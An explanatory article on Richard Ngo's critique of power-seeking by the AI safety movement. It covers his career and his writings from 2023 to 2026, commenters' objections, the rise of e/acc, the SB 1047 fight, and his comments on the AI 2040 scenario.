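# Richard Ngo's warnings about power-seeking by the AI safety movement

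## Richard Ngo and the movement he criticizes

Richard Ngo is a researcher and writer who has worked on the safety of artificial intelligence since 2018, first at DeepMind, then at OpenAI, and independently since late 2024. Since 2023 he has also criticized the movement he works within, a loose network of researchers, funders, advocates and policy staff who try to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Ngo argues that the AI safety movement seeks influence and control in ways that reduce public trust in it and can defeat its aims.

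Ngo criticizes the movement as an insider who shares its worry about AI. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), one of his latest and harshest texts, he still says that making AI pursue the goals people intend is a real and extremely important problem. He adds that most of the intellectual progress on it still comes from people close to the movement.

### From DeepMind to independent work

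Ngo grew up in Vietnam and New Zealand, studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. In 2018 he joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, as a research engineer. His team worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He and a colleague, Jan Leike, worked on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu, on the podcast *Manifold*, that he had found everyone more confused than he expected about what AGI means and what the arguments for existential risk rest on. He left DeepMind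 for a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, but dropped it after a year to join OpenAI in 2021.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted an in-house futurist and messaged Ngo on Facebook. At OpenAI, Ngo met with Altman fairly regularly and had few of the usual pressures to produce a particular kind of research. By the time of his interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he was working on governance and forecasting and had designed the course *AGI Safety Fundamentals*. In 2026 he wrote that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he took the OpenAI job. He is therefore partly describing himself when he accuses others of rationalizing their way towards power.

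He resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. That period began with the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, later left, which led Fortune (2024) to ask whether OpenAI's safety team was hollowing out. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* (2024) recounts the discovery, in the same period, that OpenAI had made departing staff sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep their equity. Brundage, who was Ngo's boss, had left three weeks before him. Ngo did not present his exit as a protest. He wrote in the message, which Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission*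 also quoted, that there was "no single main driver", and said he had enjoyed his time there.

Since then he has worked independently. According to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, he studies multi-agent intelligence, including how smaller agents combine into larger ones and how the larger ones change the values of their parts. In December 2025 he published *The Gentle Romance*, a book of science fiction stories.

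### How a small circle gained national influence

The movement took shape in the 2000s around a few websites and institutes, including LessWrong, a forum founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found. People in this circle came to divide technical work on AI into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals, and capabilities research, which tries to make them more capable. They hoped that alignment research would stay ahead of capabilities research.

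Much of the AI safety movement's money and many of its people came from effective altruism (EA), which tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. EA became known for comparing charities, for instance by the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, and some of its members concluded that preventing a catastrophe for all of humanity mattered even more. The two movements overlap but are distinct. In forum comments under the name richard_ngo, Ngo has described global health and AI safety as separate paradigms within EA. He argues that cost-effectiveness guides the first but hardly applies to the second, where talent is scarcer than money and funders struggle to recognize good research even in hindsight. He joined EA more than a decade ago and now counts himself among those who have disengaged from it.

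The technical side of the field was still tiny in 2023. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) repeated a generous estimate of 300 full-time safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on its scalable alignment team.

Events between late 2022 and late 2023 brought this small field to public attention. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among EA's largest donors and had funded AI safety; a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. EA's critics thought the case showed what people might do once they believe that good ends excuse the means. Ngo's reading is less comfortable for EA than the claim that Bankman-Fried only pretended to share its principles. He finds it plausible that Bankman-Fried held most of them quite sincerely but lacked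 the ordinary ethics that EA takes for granted.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and AI became widely discussed. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands signed. No laboratory stopped, but it had become acceptable to support a pause in public. A one-sentence statement followed in May, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, note that its signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sutskever.

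Governments then took up AI safety. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the possibility of catastrophic harm. South Korea hosted a second summit in May 2024. France hosted the next in February 2025 and dropped the word "safety" from the name.

The event that mattered most for Ngo came on 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than investors, and two of the four directors who voted him out had ties to EA. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Whatever the directors' reasons, many onlookers saw the affair as an attempted coup by the AI safety movement. Ngo, who was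 working at OpenAI at the time, later wrote that he had long accepted that the movement might have done great harm by helping to create the AGI companies, but had not changed what he did until seeing the events at OpenAI first-hand ended his complacency.

By 2026 the movement had much greater reach. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that Brad Sherman, a member of Congress, held up Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the chamber in January. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the body that oversees OpenAI's safety. Such access does not imply a popular following, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a technical community that raised the alarm before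 it had built a coalition with broad appeal. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), a member of the movement answered no, but found the outlook much worse than two years before.

### The 2023 quick take on pausing AI

Ngo's first notable criticism predates both Bletchley and the board crisis. In September 2023 the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held a week of debate on whether to pause AI development. Ngo, posting as richard_ngo, wrote a "quick take", the forum's format for short informal notes. When a reader prompted him, he added that he worked at OpenAI. He asked how campaigning for a pause would affect the campaigners, leaving aside whether a pause would be good policy, and sketched two futures for the AI safety community.

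In the first, it becomes the community that knows the most advanced models best. Bright young researchers keep turning up in its spaces because people go there to "nerd out about the models". It feels like early hacker culture. People build demonstrations at hackathons, use AI to speed up their own research, and develop the intuitions that good research needs by working with the models constantly. Everyone picks up the core ideas of alignment as background knowledge. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent and reasonable people are ready to staff the institutions and make them work.

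In the second future, the community comes to resemble the environmentalist movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most competent ones. Its members tell machine learning researchers that they are "worse than Hitler", which Ngo said had happened to a friend. Some hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because it feels like contributing to the problem (also a true story, according to Ngo), much as some environmentalists refuse to fly. Others exaggerate the dangers of existing models to win support. Members come to treat despair as proof that someone is serious. Just as environmentalists have often blocked nuclear power and other useful responses to climate change, safety advocates block some of the most valuable alignment research for fear that it will speed up AI or help someone misuse it. They don't say they want to slow this research down, but they put up such high barriers that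 researchers cannot get access to the models they need to study. The resulting regulation is full of loopholes because the movement cared more about making a statement than about the details.

Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures. But he argued that a focus on technical alignment had so far steered the movement away from the second, and that this was changing, partly because many people had come to think technical progress was hopeless. He thought this despair was unreasonable because leading experts have often badly underestimated the growth of knowledge. He wrote that public advocacy for strong measures could be valuable, but that people who advocated a pause should look for ways to get the benefits without closing off the first future.

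More readers disagreed than agreed, as Ngo himself noted. One commenter argued that the contrast was persuasive only because it described one future favorably and the other unfavorably, and that it would work just as well reversed. In the reversed version, the researchers make steady progress on a few topics, but too little and too late, or even speed up the race by drawing talent into capabilities work. The advocates, like the better part of the environmental movement, build coalitions among very different interests, win national legislation and international cooperation, and move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Advocacy then looks like the grown-up choice. The commenter recommended judging specific proposals on their merits.

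Ngo conceded that he was pumping intuitions and defended doing so. He replied that he too wanted AI development to go more slowly, and that the real disagreement was about culture. He argued that refusing to pay for ChatGPT works mainly as a signal about norms, because the money is negligible to OpenAI, and he doubted that hacker culture could have grown up among people who boycotted computers. He also argued that climate activists did well at getting money into renewable energy, but that in alignment research money is less of a bottleneck, progress is harder to measure, and the target moves faster. A movement that trades clear thinking for success at activism would therefore lose more in AI than it did in climate.

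That argument is better than the two sketches, though narrower, and it rests on a guess about how activism changes activists. Ngo's evidence was a couple of anecdotes and the comparison with environmentalism. Minh Nguyen, who had organized climate protests with Fridays for Future, disputed the comparison. Nguyen said that in their experience activists and mainstream scientists had presented a united front, and that the movement had done good on balance, although its stance on nuclear power was as foolish as Ngo implied. Ngo answered that he was describing a possible future, not the present, and that he was less sure than Nguyen how the gains in renewables compared with the losses in nuclear power, a question neither of them had the figures to settle.

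Another reader accepted the danger but disagreed with Ngo's explanation for it. In this reader's view, people had begun to support a pause because they now expected AGI sooner, which left less time for technical work to succeed, not because they had decided the work was hopeless. If so, Ngo's reminder that experts underestimate scientific progress doesn't address their concern, because even fast progress could come too late.

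Lukas Gloor raised the objection that has held up best. He wrote that the first future hardly addressed the risk that safety research itself yields discoveries that make AI more capable, or the fact that some people who love the technical work lack the moral seriousness to hold back. Ngo agreed that the risk was real but thought EA circles often overstated it. Three years later, Gloor's objection had become Ngo's own main criticism. A hint of this change was already in the same thread, where Ngo told another commenter that the line between alignment and capabilities was useful to a person choosing a project but far too blurry for a society to organize itself around.

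The 2023 note was about culture. Power became the explicit subject in the texts that followed:

- **July 2024:** a forum post in which Ngo argues that the movement tends by its structure to seek power, and that this provokes resistance.
- **2024, published in March 2025:** a talk in which he calls for a third wave of AI safety that takes politics seriously.
- **2025:** threads on X in which he pursues the criticism in short form.
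- **August 2026:** a series of retrospectives, opening with *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, in which he charges the movement with advancing the technology it feared.

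## The argument that seeking power provokes resistance

On 16 July 2024, while he still worked at OpenAI, Ngo posted *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The post is short and abstract, and criticizes no organization by name. Ngo claimed that the AI safety movement tends to act in ways that increase its power, that the wider world resists groups that do this, and that strategies built on gaining power will get riskier as AI becomes more important. He said he mainly wanted people to notice these dynamics, though the post ends with some advice.

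### The three claims

Ngo calls a group structurally power-seeking if it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. The word "structurally" takes motive out of the definition. A group can qualify without containing a single selfish or ambitious person. Ngo says outright that nobody can get anything done without some power-seeking, and that doing the right thing for the right reasons often involves gaining power. He gives six examples from AI safety:

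- raising a lot of money
- gaining influence inside governments and companies
- trying to control how the values of AI systems are shaped
- favoring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants
- keeping research and model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from release
- recruiting high school and college students

Most advocacy groups seek power to some degree, but Ngo thinks the AI safety movement does so more than most, and he gives three reasons. First, its members lean more towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and someone who reasons backwards from a desired result will usually find that more power would help. People who put rules or good character first are more likely to find seeking power distasteful. Second, members feel unusual urgency and responsibility, since many expect the rest of the world to act too late and conclude that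 somebody needs a central plan. Third, the movement focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and the risks it addresses are abstract, and partly because its founders set that pattern.

Outsiders may resist a group's bid for power even if its motives are good, because they can't verify those motives. Suppose a group asks for limits on who may publish powerful AI models and says it wants to prevent a disaster. A cynical group would make the same request and give the same reasons, because people who want power are good at finding public-spirited arguments for it. But outsiders can often see who would end up stronger. Ngo therefore thinks it sensible for people to judge a proposal by its effect on the balance of power, even though this will sometimes block a good policy.

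He describes the resulting resistance as defence mechanisms. The ones he had seen used against AI safety were public criticism of laboratories for withholding models, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, journalism that treats the movement as a conspiracy, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI will follow, and a rival movement for faster, open AI. He wrote that bad publicity is easy to overrate and that avoiding it often does more harm than enduring it. But he added that damage to a reputation accumulates and encourages an "us vs them" mindset, which makes it harder to find out what is true.

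His third claim is that influence over AI will become harder to win. People who took AGI seriously early could gain it easily because few others thought that control over AI was worth fighting for. Safety advocates, for example, helped to found three leading AGI companies. As control becomes more valuable, Ngo expects people who are extremely good at winning power struggles to join in, making a strategy that depends on beating them less likely to succeed. He recommended legitimacy and competence instead.

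Ngo later added a passage, which he thought might be the most important in practice, about people who feel that their job is to "ensure" that AI goes well or to find a plan that is "sufficient" for it. Such a plan has to work even when other people behave unreasonably, which gives the planner a reason to control them. When they push back, the planner sees more things going wrong, worries more and seeks more control, which provokes more pushback. Ngo wrote that only the US president should think this way, "and maybe not even then", and that everyone else should make contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates.

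Each step is plausible, but the loop continues only if the planner takes resistance as a sign of danger, when it might be a sign that the plan is bad. Ngo said in the comments that he thought a kind of internal alarm bell drove the "ensure" mindset more than careful weighing of costs and benefits did. He knows the people concerned and may well be right, but the post doesn't describe anyone going through the loop.

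### What counts as seeking power

One commenter questioned the breadth of Ngo's definition with the example of Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to meet someone who can help her get a job in housing policy. This seems to fit the definition, yet hardly anyone would call it power-seeking or resist her. Ngo compared the problem to the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which one grain is not a heap and a million grains are, though no single grain makes the difference. He answered that going to one event isn't power-seeking, but taking every opportunity to pitch oneself to the most powerful people in reach is.

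The commenter also suspected Ngo of switching between a strong claim, that any gain in influence triggers resistance, and a weaker one, that some ways of seeking influence have downsides people underestimate. Ngo did not accept the weaker version as his claim. He said his claim was about the outcome of gaining power in general, and that he had never said power-seeking was bad overall.

The answer about the heap is fair, since plenty of useful words lack a sharp boundary. But it makes the argument depend on how much power each movement seeks, which nobody in the debate had measured, so Ngo's comparison remains an informed impression. Another commenter asked whether he was sure that the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one, sought less power than AI safety does. Reorganizing society around ecological sustainability sounds at least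 as ambitious as getting AI companies to take alignment seriously. Ngo replied that he had written "most other advocacy groups", not all, and that movements differ in too many ways to rank. He said this was why he had pointed to particular features, and he added rapid growth to them.

Others doubted that there was a single community. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, argued that Lightcone and the larger EA institutions did not share a power base. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, could not fund Lightcone because its main donor forbade it. Habryka had even worked, within limits he thought reasonable, to get the EA community to shut down. Ngo compared this argument to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbor that Episcopalians have nothing to do with Baptists. He said people usefully speak of "big tech" as a power base even though its companies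 compete ferociously. He proposed judging whether a group is a power base by how fierce its infighting is and how many policies all its factions support. On both counts he thought AI safety was cohesive, though he agreed that Lightcone was among its least power-seeking parts.

Ngo's position is stronger for his own purpose, because outsiders who can't check the movement's motives can't check how it divides into factions either. But if they see one movement, an organization that follows his advice and shows restraint will still share the backlash that a grasping one provokes, so it will gain little from its restraint.

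The hardest test of this argument was the "pivotal act" that MIRI researchers had discussed, in which someone uses a controllable AI, just powerful enough for the job, to stop everyone else from building a more dangerous one. Their usual example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though they did not offer it as a workable plan. One commenter called any such plan incredibly power-grabbing by normal standards, saying it would begin as something like terrorism and might have to become insurrection, because the government would surely try to take control of the system.

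Habryka replied that it matters who is supposed to act. Someone who urges the US government or an AI company to stop rival projects does not become powerful by doing so, he argued, because they end up in charge of neither. As far as he knew, MIRI had only discussed what somebody with such a system should do. Others remembered that MIRI had early on planned to build and deploy the AI itself, and they doubted that it would hand over a working system to a government it thought incompetent.

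Ngo thought they were all missing his point. In his view, MIRI was trying to accumulate a lot of power and promising to use it in the right way, and defence mechanisms respond to the accumulation regardless of the promise. This doesn't fully answer Habryka's distinction, because an advocate who persuades a state to control AI has centralized power without necessarily gaining much of it. Ngo's best answer, elsewhere in the thread, was that most proposals for safety regulation would let AI safety people decide which models are allowed. That is true of only some proposals, so the charge has to be argued separately for each bill.

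The MIRI case is also hard to reconcile with his second claim. By his account, MIRI had the most extreme ambition in the movement's history, yet it met little resistance beyond accusations of being a cult, because the power it sought was "too weird" to alarm people. Resistance therefore seems to depend less on how much power a group wants than on whether people believe the group could get it.

### Whether power itself is what people resist

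Another critic accepted that AI safety meets unusual hostility but denied that power-seeking explains it. Harvard, Goldman Sachs and the trading firm Jane Street recruit more elite students than all the EA groups, and control more money than Open Philanthropy. The Gates Foundation works with dozens of governments and sometimes lobbies them. The critic said that only Goldman among these has a bad reputation, and that its reputation is for greed. The critic argued that people resist those who disempower others or break norms as they gain power. According to the critic, FTX's crimes and AI safety's openly consequentialist outlook made people fear that the movement would take power by any means, and the movement had no credible way to promise otherwise and was bad at diplomacy.

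Ngo disputed the examples. He argued that Jane Street wants to earn money, which is normal for a company, and has little political agenda. Bill Gates, he said, has become a symbol of hated global elites and the subject of many conspiracy theories, even though his foundation mostly keeps to widely accepted causes. But Ngo conceded that "gaining power triggers defence mechanisms" was only a first approximation. He accepted the critic's list as a good start and suggested adding a broad and contested political agenda, opaque dealings with other powerful actors, and unlimited room to expand.

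That concession brings the two positions close together, but they still imply different behavior. If people resist a movement because of how it acts, it can keep gaining power as long as it does so openly and within accepted norms, but if they resist it because of the power itself, acting this way will only delay their resistance.

Commenters quickly raised the case of OpenAI, because the post did not at first disclose that Ngo worked there. One wrote that OpenAI was seeking more power than any group in history, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from getting it. The suspicion was that people who stay at OpenAI tend to sincerely hold beliefs that suit the company; nobody accused Ngo of dishonesty. The commenter added that a tobacco company employee may have good advice for anti-smoking campaigners, but should say who employs them.

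Ngo added a disclaimer and a paragraph about AGI companies, in which he wrote that they are strongly power-seeking too and that this is a big reason for society's hostility towards them. He said he had left them aside because the idea was mostly "priced in", meaning that people already expect companies to seek power and allow for it.

The disclaimer deals with disclosure. The rest of the answer is weaker, because people can expect a company to seek power and still fail to restrain it. OpenAI attracted a lot of hostility and kept growing, and Altman survived his board's attempt to remove him. Ngo could fairly say that he predicted backlash, not that it would succeed. But a safety advocate might ask why backlash should be a strong deterrent if the most power-seeking actors in the field have survived it.

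He no longer spares his old employer in *What just happened?*, written long after he left. He names Altman as the most notable example of someone pursuing "enormously power-seeking strategies" and, to a lesser extent, Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic. He complains that the alignment community gave both the benefit of the doubt for years.

### Open-weight models and the rise of e/acc

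Ngo's main example of backlash is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. When a reader asked how safety advocates could have caused it, he answered that e/acc had come together to defend open-weight models, usually called open source in the debate, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and change them. Ngo called attacking these models a "massive own goal". He wrote that it had won little of lasting value and, because e/acc had significant links to Donald Trump's movement, might lead directly to a White House hostile to AI regulation.

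Ngo claimed that safety advocates had helped turn e/acc from anonymous Twitter accounts into an organized political force, though he wasn't saying they had invented enthusiasm for technology. He thought their hostility to open source was perhaps the biggest single driver, since movements form more easily around an enemy. He had seen e/acc flags daring the authorities to come and take people's GPUs. He had also talked to libertarians who were too mature for internet memes but had moved in the same direction through shared opposition to SB 1047, a California bill, then before the legislature, that would have made developers of the largest models take steps against catastrophic harm. Ngo also pointed out that Silicon Valley had quarreled with Democrats for a decade before anyone organized to fight back, so disagreement alone does not produce a political fight.

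His critics thought the fight with e/acc would have come anyway. E/acc's central belief is that faster technological progress is good, and any policy that slows AI contradicts it, so safety advocates could have kept quiet about open source and still clashed with e/acc over the next proposal. Another commenter suspected that accelerationists had been looking for long-term disagreements from the start, and would have been satisfied only if safety advocates had declared open source safe forever. A small community also couldn't have kept everyone quiet. Geoffrey Hinton, who doesn't answer to any such group, had compared open release to giving everyone nuclear weapons.

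Ngo replied that pro-innovation feeling could have gone into some other cause. Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican politician, was strongly against regulation without having strong views on AI. But when a critic asked for more evidence that AI safety had caused the change, Ngo said no "legible" evidence came to mind. He was relying on impressions he had formed as one of the few people with friends on both sides.

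In *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, winter 2024), Nadia Asparouhova dates e/acc to a tweet of May 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The movement's name was a jab at EA, and AI safety was one of its chief adversaries. One founder said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose", which is very close to the reaction Ngo describes. But Asparouhova argues that quarrels about AI don't explain why e/acc became popular among technologists who had nothing to do with AI. She attributes its popularity to years of public hostility to the tech industry and to engineers who were tired of feeling ashamed of their work.

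Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race* (2023), described e/acc's coming-out party in San Francisco in November 2023. The party was called "Keep AI Open", and one sign showed a neural network with the words "Come and Take It", so openness and the fear of confiscation were plainly on people's minds. The party took place months before SB 1047 existed, and the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had already declared their support for e/acc. The bill may have brought in new opponents, as Ngo's point about libertarians suggests, but it came too late to explain e/acc's slogan or its rich supporters. Earlier events, such as the pause letter of March 2023, are more plausible causes. E/acc also provoked people who favored regulation. Asparouhova recounts that in the same month, the musician Grimes warned e/acc's founders that they were making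 people at nonprofits panic and agitate for regulation.

Andreessen matters most here because he linked e/acc to money and to Trump. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports him saying that meetings with officials in May 2024 played a key role in his endorsement of Trump. Mind Matters, a news site about AI, quotes him as saying that officials described a future in which two or three large companies would control AI under direct government regulation and there would be no start-ups. That would closely fit Ngo's mechanism, in which a perceived grab for control produces a powerful enemy. But it is one participant's account, and it concerns White House staff, not the AI safety movement. Andreessen had also given a different reason in July 2024, when he called Joe Biden's plan to tax unrealized capital gains the "final straw",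 according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

The evidence from the fight over SB 1047 is similarly mixed. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm and other investors had opposed it, and all of them had commercial reasons to. Some people with no obvious stake did reason as Ngo predicted. One commenter on *Sad times for AI safety* (2024), a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lamenting the veto, objected that without open models power would pass to "bureaucrats and big players". Yet Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. That margin would be hard to explain if the public at large had recoiled from a perceived power grab.

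If Ngo is right, money and new members should have flowed to e/acc after particular attacks on open-weight models, and bills that left such models alone should have met much weaker opposition than equally costly bills that did not. If his critics are right, opposition should depend on how costly a bill is, regardless of what the bill says about openness. Dated records of donations and lobbying would help test these predictions, as would interviews with people who joined e/acc, but nobody in the exchange produced any. The existing evidence supports a smaller claim than Ngo's, that talk of restricting open models gave e/acc a grievance that it used well. It doesn't show whether e/acc would have stayed a joke without that grievance.

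Backing Trump also did not bring the accelerationists all they had hoped for. 404 Media mocked them in *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, using "decel", their own insult for people who want to slow technology down.

### Whether polarization was avoidable

A later reviewer on LessWrong gave *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* a score of zero. The reviewer did not dispute Ngo's facts but thought he and his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue from becoming partisan in the United States. The reviewer argued that Americans have sorted themselves socially by party, so any issue that becomes prominent will polarize unless the voting system changes, and that advocates need prominence to get laws passed. If this is right, Ngo's advice may be sound, but following it would not remove the trade-off between passing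 laws and avoiding polarization.

Some early evidence counts against this strong version of the argument. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT made AI a public topic. Republicans were consistently less favorable to regulation than Democrats, so the party gap predates the fight over SB 1047, and safety advocates cannot have created it there. But support for regulation rose as attention to AI grew. By 2023 a majority of the Republican officials favored it, and there were some signs that the gap was narrowing.

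The surveys covered local officials, not members of Congress, and ended before the hardest fights began. SB 1047 did not divide people neatly by party, though. A Democratic state senator wrote it, but former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Democrat, opposed it, and a Democratic governor then vetoed it. Elon Musk, by then a Trump supporter, backed it.

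## Whether AI safety can succeed without seeking power

If gaining power provokes resistance, the movement needs ways to reach its goals with less power. Ngo proposed several in 2024. His critics replied that people without power will be unable to stop a catastrophe that may be close.

### What Ngo would do instead

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* recommends prioritizing legitimacy and competence, and Ngo explained in the comments that he did not mean either as a cleverer way to gain power. Both involve tradeoffs, since a movement that prioritizes legitimacy makes it harder to carry out its own ideas when others disagree, and one that prioritizes competence tries less hard to get its own people into office.

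Ngo used "legitimacy" to mean work such as informing the public or designing mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated, even after AGI arrives. Outsiders are much less likely to see such work as a grab for power.

Ngo wrote that people are mostly in the same position, because AGI threatens to displace all of us. Many make predictable mistakes about AI because they don't yet take AGI seriously, but he expected them to make fewer as the risks became less speculative. Capable skeptics will probably change their minds in time, but worrying about AI doesn't make an incompetent person competent. He therefore argued that a decision-maker's competence, the ability to respond sensibly to confusing and stressful events, matters more than whether they worry about AI today.

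He also advised advocates not to try to cover every danger. He said a proposal should be useless in, say, 20 percent of the scenarios its author fears, or leave 20 percent of the work to others, because going after the last 20 percent provokes disproportionate opposition. He argued that someone who expects catastrophe to start in a big company or a government should basically ignore open-weight models, since regulating them would be like putting out candles while the house is on fire. This advice follows from his warning against trying to "ensure" a good outcome, but it is risky because the advocate has to choose the right 20 percent to leave out and somebody else has to cover it.

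### Why the third wave needs virtue

Ngo fitted these ideas into a history of the movement in a 2024 talk at EA Global Boston, which he published in March 2025 as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*. In the first wave, from about 2005 to 2013, people in EA and AI safety worked out their main ideas. They had to question what others took for granted, and consequentialism suited them. In the second wave, they built organizations, including Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team, and looked for a few enormous successes. People growing an organization are tempted to lie or manipulate a little, so this wave also needed deontology, meaning firm rules. The third wave began when the movement started to affect whole countries, through the collapse of FTX, the drama at OpenAI and the safety summits.

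Ngo thinks the old habits fail at this scale. When a start-up fails, it goes bankrupt and little else happens, so its founders can reasonably chase the biggest possible success. But an AI law can do massive harm as easily as massive good. Rules also give less guidance in politics, where a shady person can do a lot of damage without crossing a clear line. He concluded that the third wave needs virtue ethics, in which people do "the right things for the right reasons", so others want to work with them. He did not want people driven by guilt or heroic responsibility in charge of sensitive matters. He compared the movement to first responders, who are important but make a mess if they try to do the whole job themselves.

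In the comments on Ngo's talk, the LessWrong user Raemon objected that "be virtuous" is too vague to act on, because it matters a lot which virtues one has in mind. By September 2026 Ngo had become more specific. After Christiano joined OpenAI's board, Ngo resigned his membership of Constellation, an office shared by several AI safety organizations, and asked for "courage and honesty", especially when talking about the AGI companies. He also said he prefers simple acts, such as quitting a company, because everyone knows what happened. Outsiders can't check a researcher's plan to stay and agitate from inside, he argued, and such a plan is easy to rationalize.

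That answer is more useful to someone who works at an AI company than to a legislator choosing between bills. In the same series of comments, Ngo said he had no strong opinion on whether to try to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Fear of anarchy and fear of concentrated power

In the talk, Ngo predicted that nearly everyone would become an AI safety person as AI grew more powerful. The main conflict would then be between two groups that both fear AI, but for different reasons.

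One group fears anarchy, since AI might let a few terrorists make a biological weapon that once required some of the world's best researchers. This group naturally favors central control. The other fears that a few officials or companies could gain concentrated power by controlling AI and shape how everyone in a country interacts with it, so it naturally favors decentralization and openness. Ngo associated the first fear with Democrats and East Coast elites, and the second with Republicans, West Coast elites and Elon Musk. He found both fears reasonable, but said he leaned towards the second and that most of his audience probably leaned towards the first.

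Efforts to prevent anarchy can concentrate power, and vice versa. For example, an agency strong enough to stop every dangerous model could also decide who gets to have powerful AI. Ngo cited the US Constitution as an attempt to prevent both dangers through checks and balances. He said an agency that simply gets to "veto or not veto AI deployments" would not be enough, because both sides have to be able to trust the arrangement, and the checks must become more robust as AI becomes more important. He also wanted governments to use AI to govern, for example to provide a neutral opinion in a political conflict. One commenter liked that idea but worried that whoever built such an adviser could rig it to justify any policy the government preferred. Ngo admitted that he didn't yet know what his proposal would look like in practice.

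Several readers thought Ngo's politics had influenced his analysis. He said the United States' economy had grown faster than Europe's essentially because of lighter regulation, but one commenter calculated that population growth explained almost the whole gap. Another pointed out that fear of concentrated power isn't limited to the right, since the American left has campaigned for years against the unaccountable power of big technology companies. Ngo agreed about corporate power but replied that political insiders, whom he saw gathering on the Democratic side, find it hard to oppose the growth of the state.

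Ngo conceded more about Musk, whom he had described as wanting to decentralize control over information. A user called Isopropylpod cited reports that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, had temporarily blocked criticism of Musk. The official explanation blamed a new employee. Habryka thought Musk wanted other things more than openness. Ngo agreed that he should have distinguished people's platforms from what they really want. He wrote that, more accurately, they favor decentralization "until you're in a position where you can centralize power yourself", though he thought this was probably a bit too cynical.

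When another reader suspected Ngo of courting the right, he answered that the simplest explanation was that he was right-wing, "in the MAGA sense not just the libertarian sense". He had also planned to pay for essays on the movement's past mistakes. When a critic worried that he would be paying people to agree with him, Ngo called the complaint fair and said it was roughly why he had not yet offered the money.

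These exchanges weaken Ngo's account of the two parties more than his case for checks on power. If people who promise decentralization are likely to abandon it once they hold power, the case for constraining whoever wins is stronger.

### The race with China as a default

Ngo applied the same thinking to foreign policy in 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040*. In the scenario's recommended path, Plan A, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and humanity hands control of the world to AI systems in 2040. The group had employed Ngo as a part-time consultant and asked him to publish his remaining criticisms alongside the launch.

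Ngo objected that the paper treats a race as the default and makes mutual restraint look naive. He expects AI to cause serious political disruption in both the United States and China well before it becomes superintelligent. Republicans fear a repeat of the social media censorship they have complained about for a decade, Democrats fear powerful technology entrepreneurs, and Chinese leaders value stability above almost everything, so all of them would then have their own reasons to slow down. Ngo compared the paper's reasoning to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who favored a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union on game-theoretic grounds, although the two superpowers ultimately avoided nuclear war. He argued that safety advocates help bring about a race by saying that one is coming.

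He would rather build any treaty on existing domestic regulation, because leaders could use a deal imposed from above to consolidate power at home. He also thought the scenario's handover to AI systems was far too abrupt. They take over two years after alignment becomes a science in 2038, which leaves ordinary people no time to understand and consent to the change.

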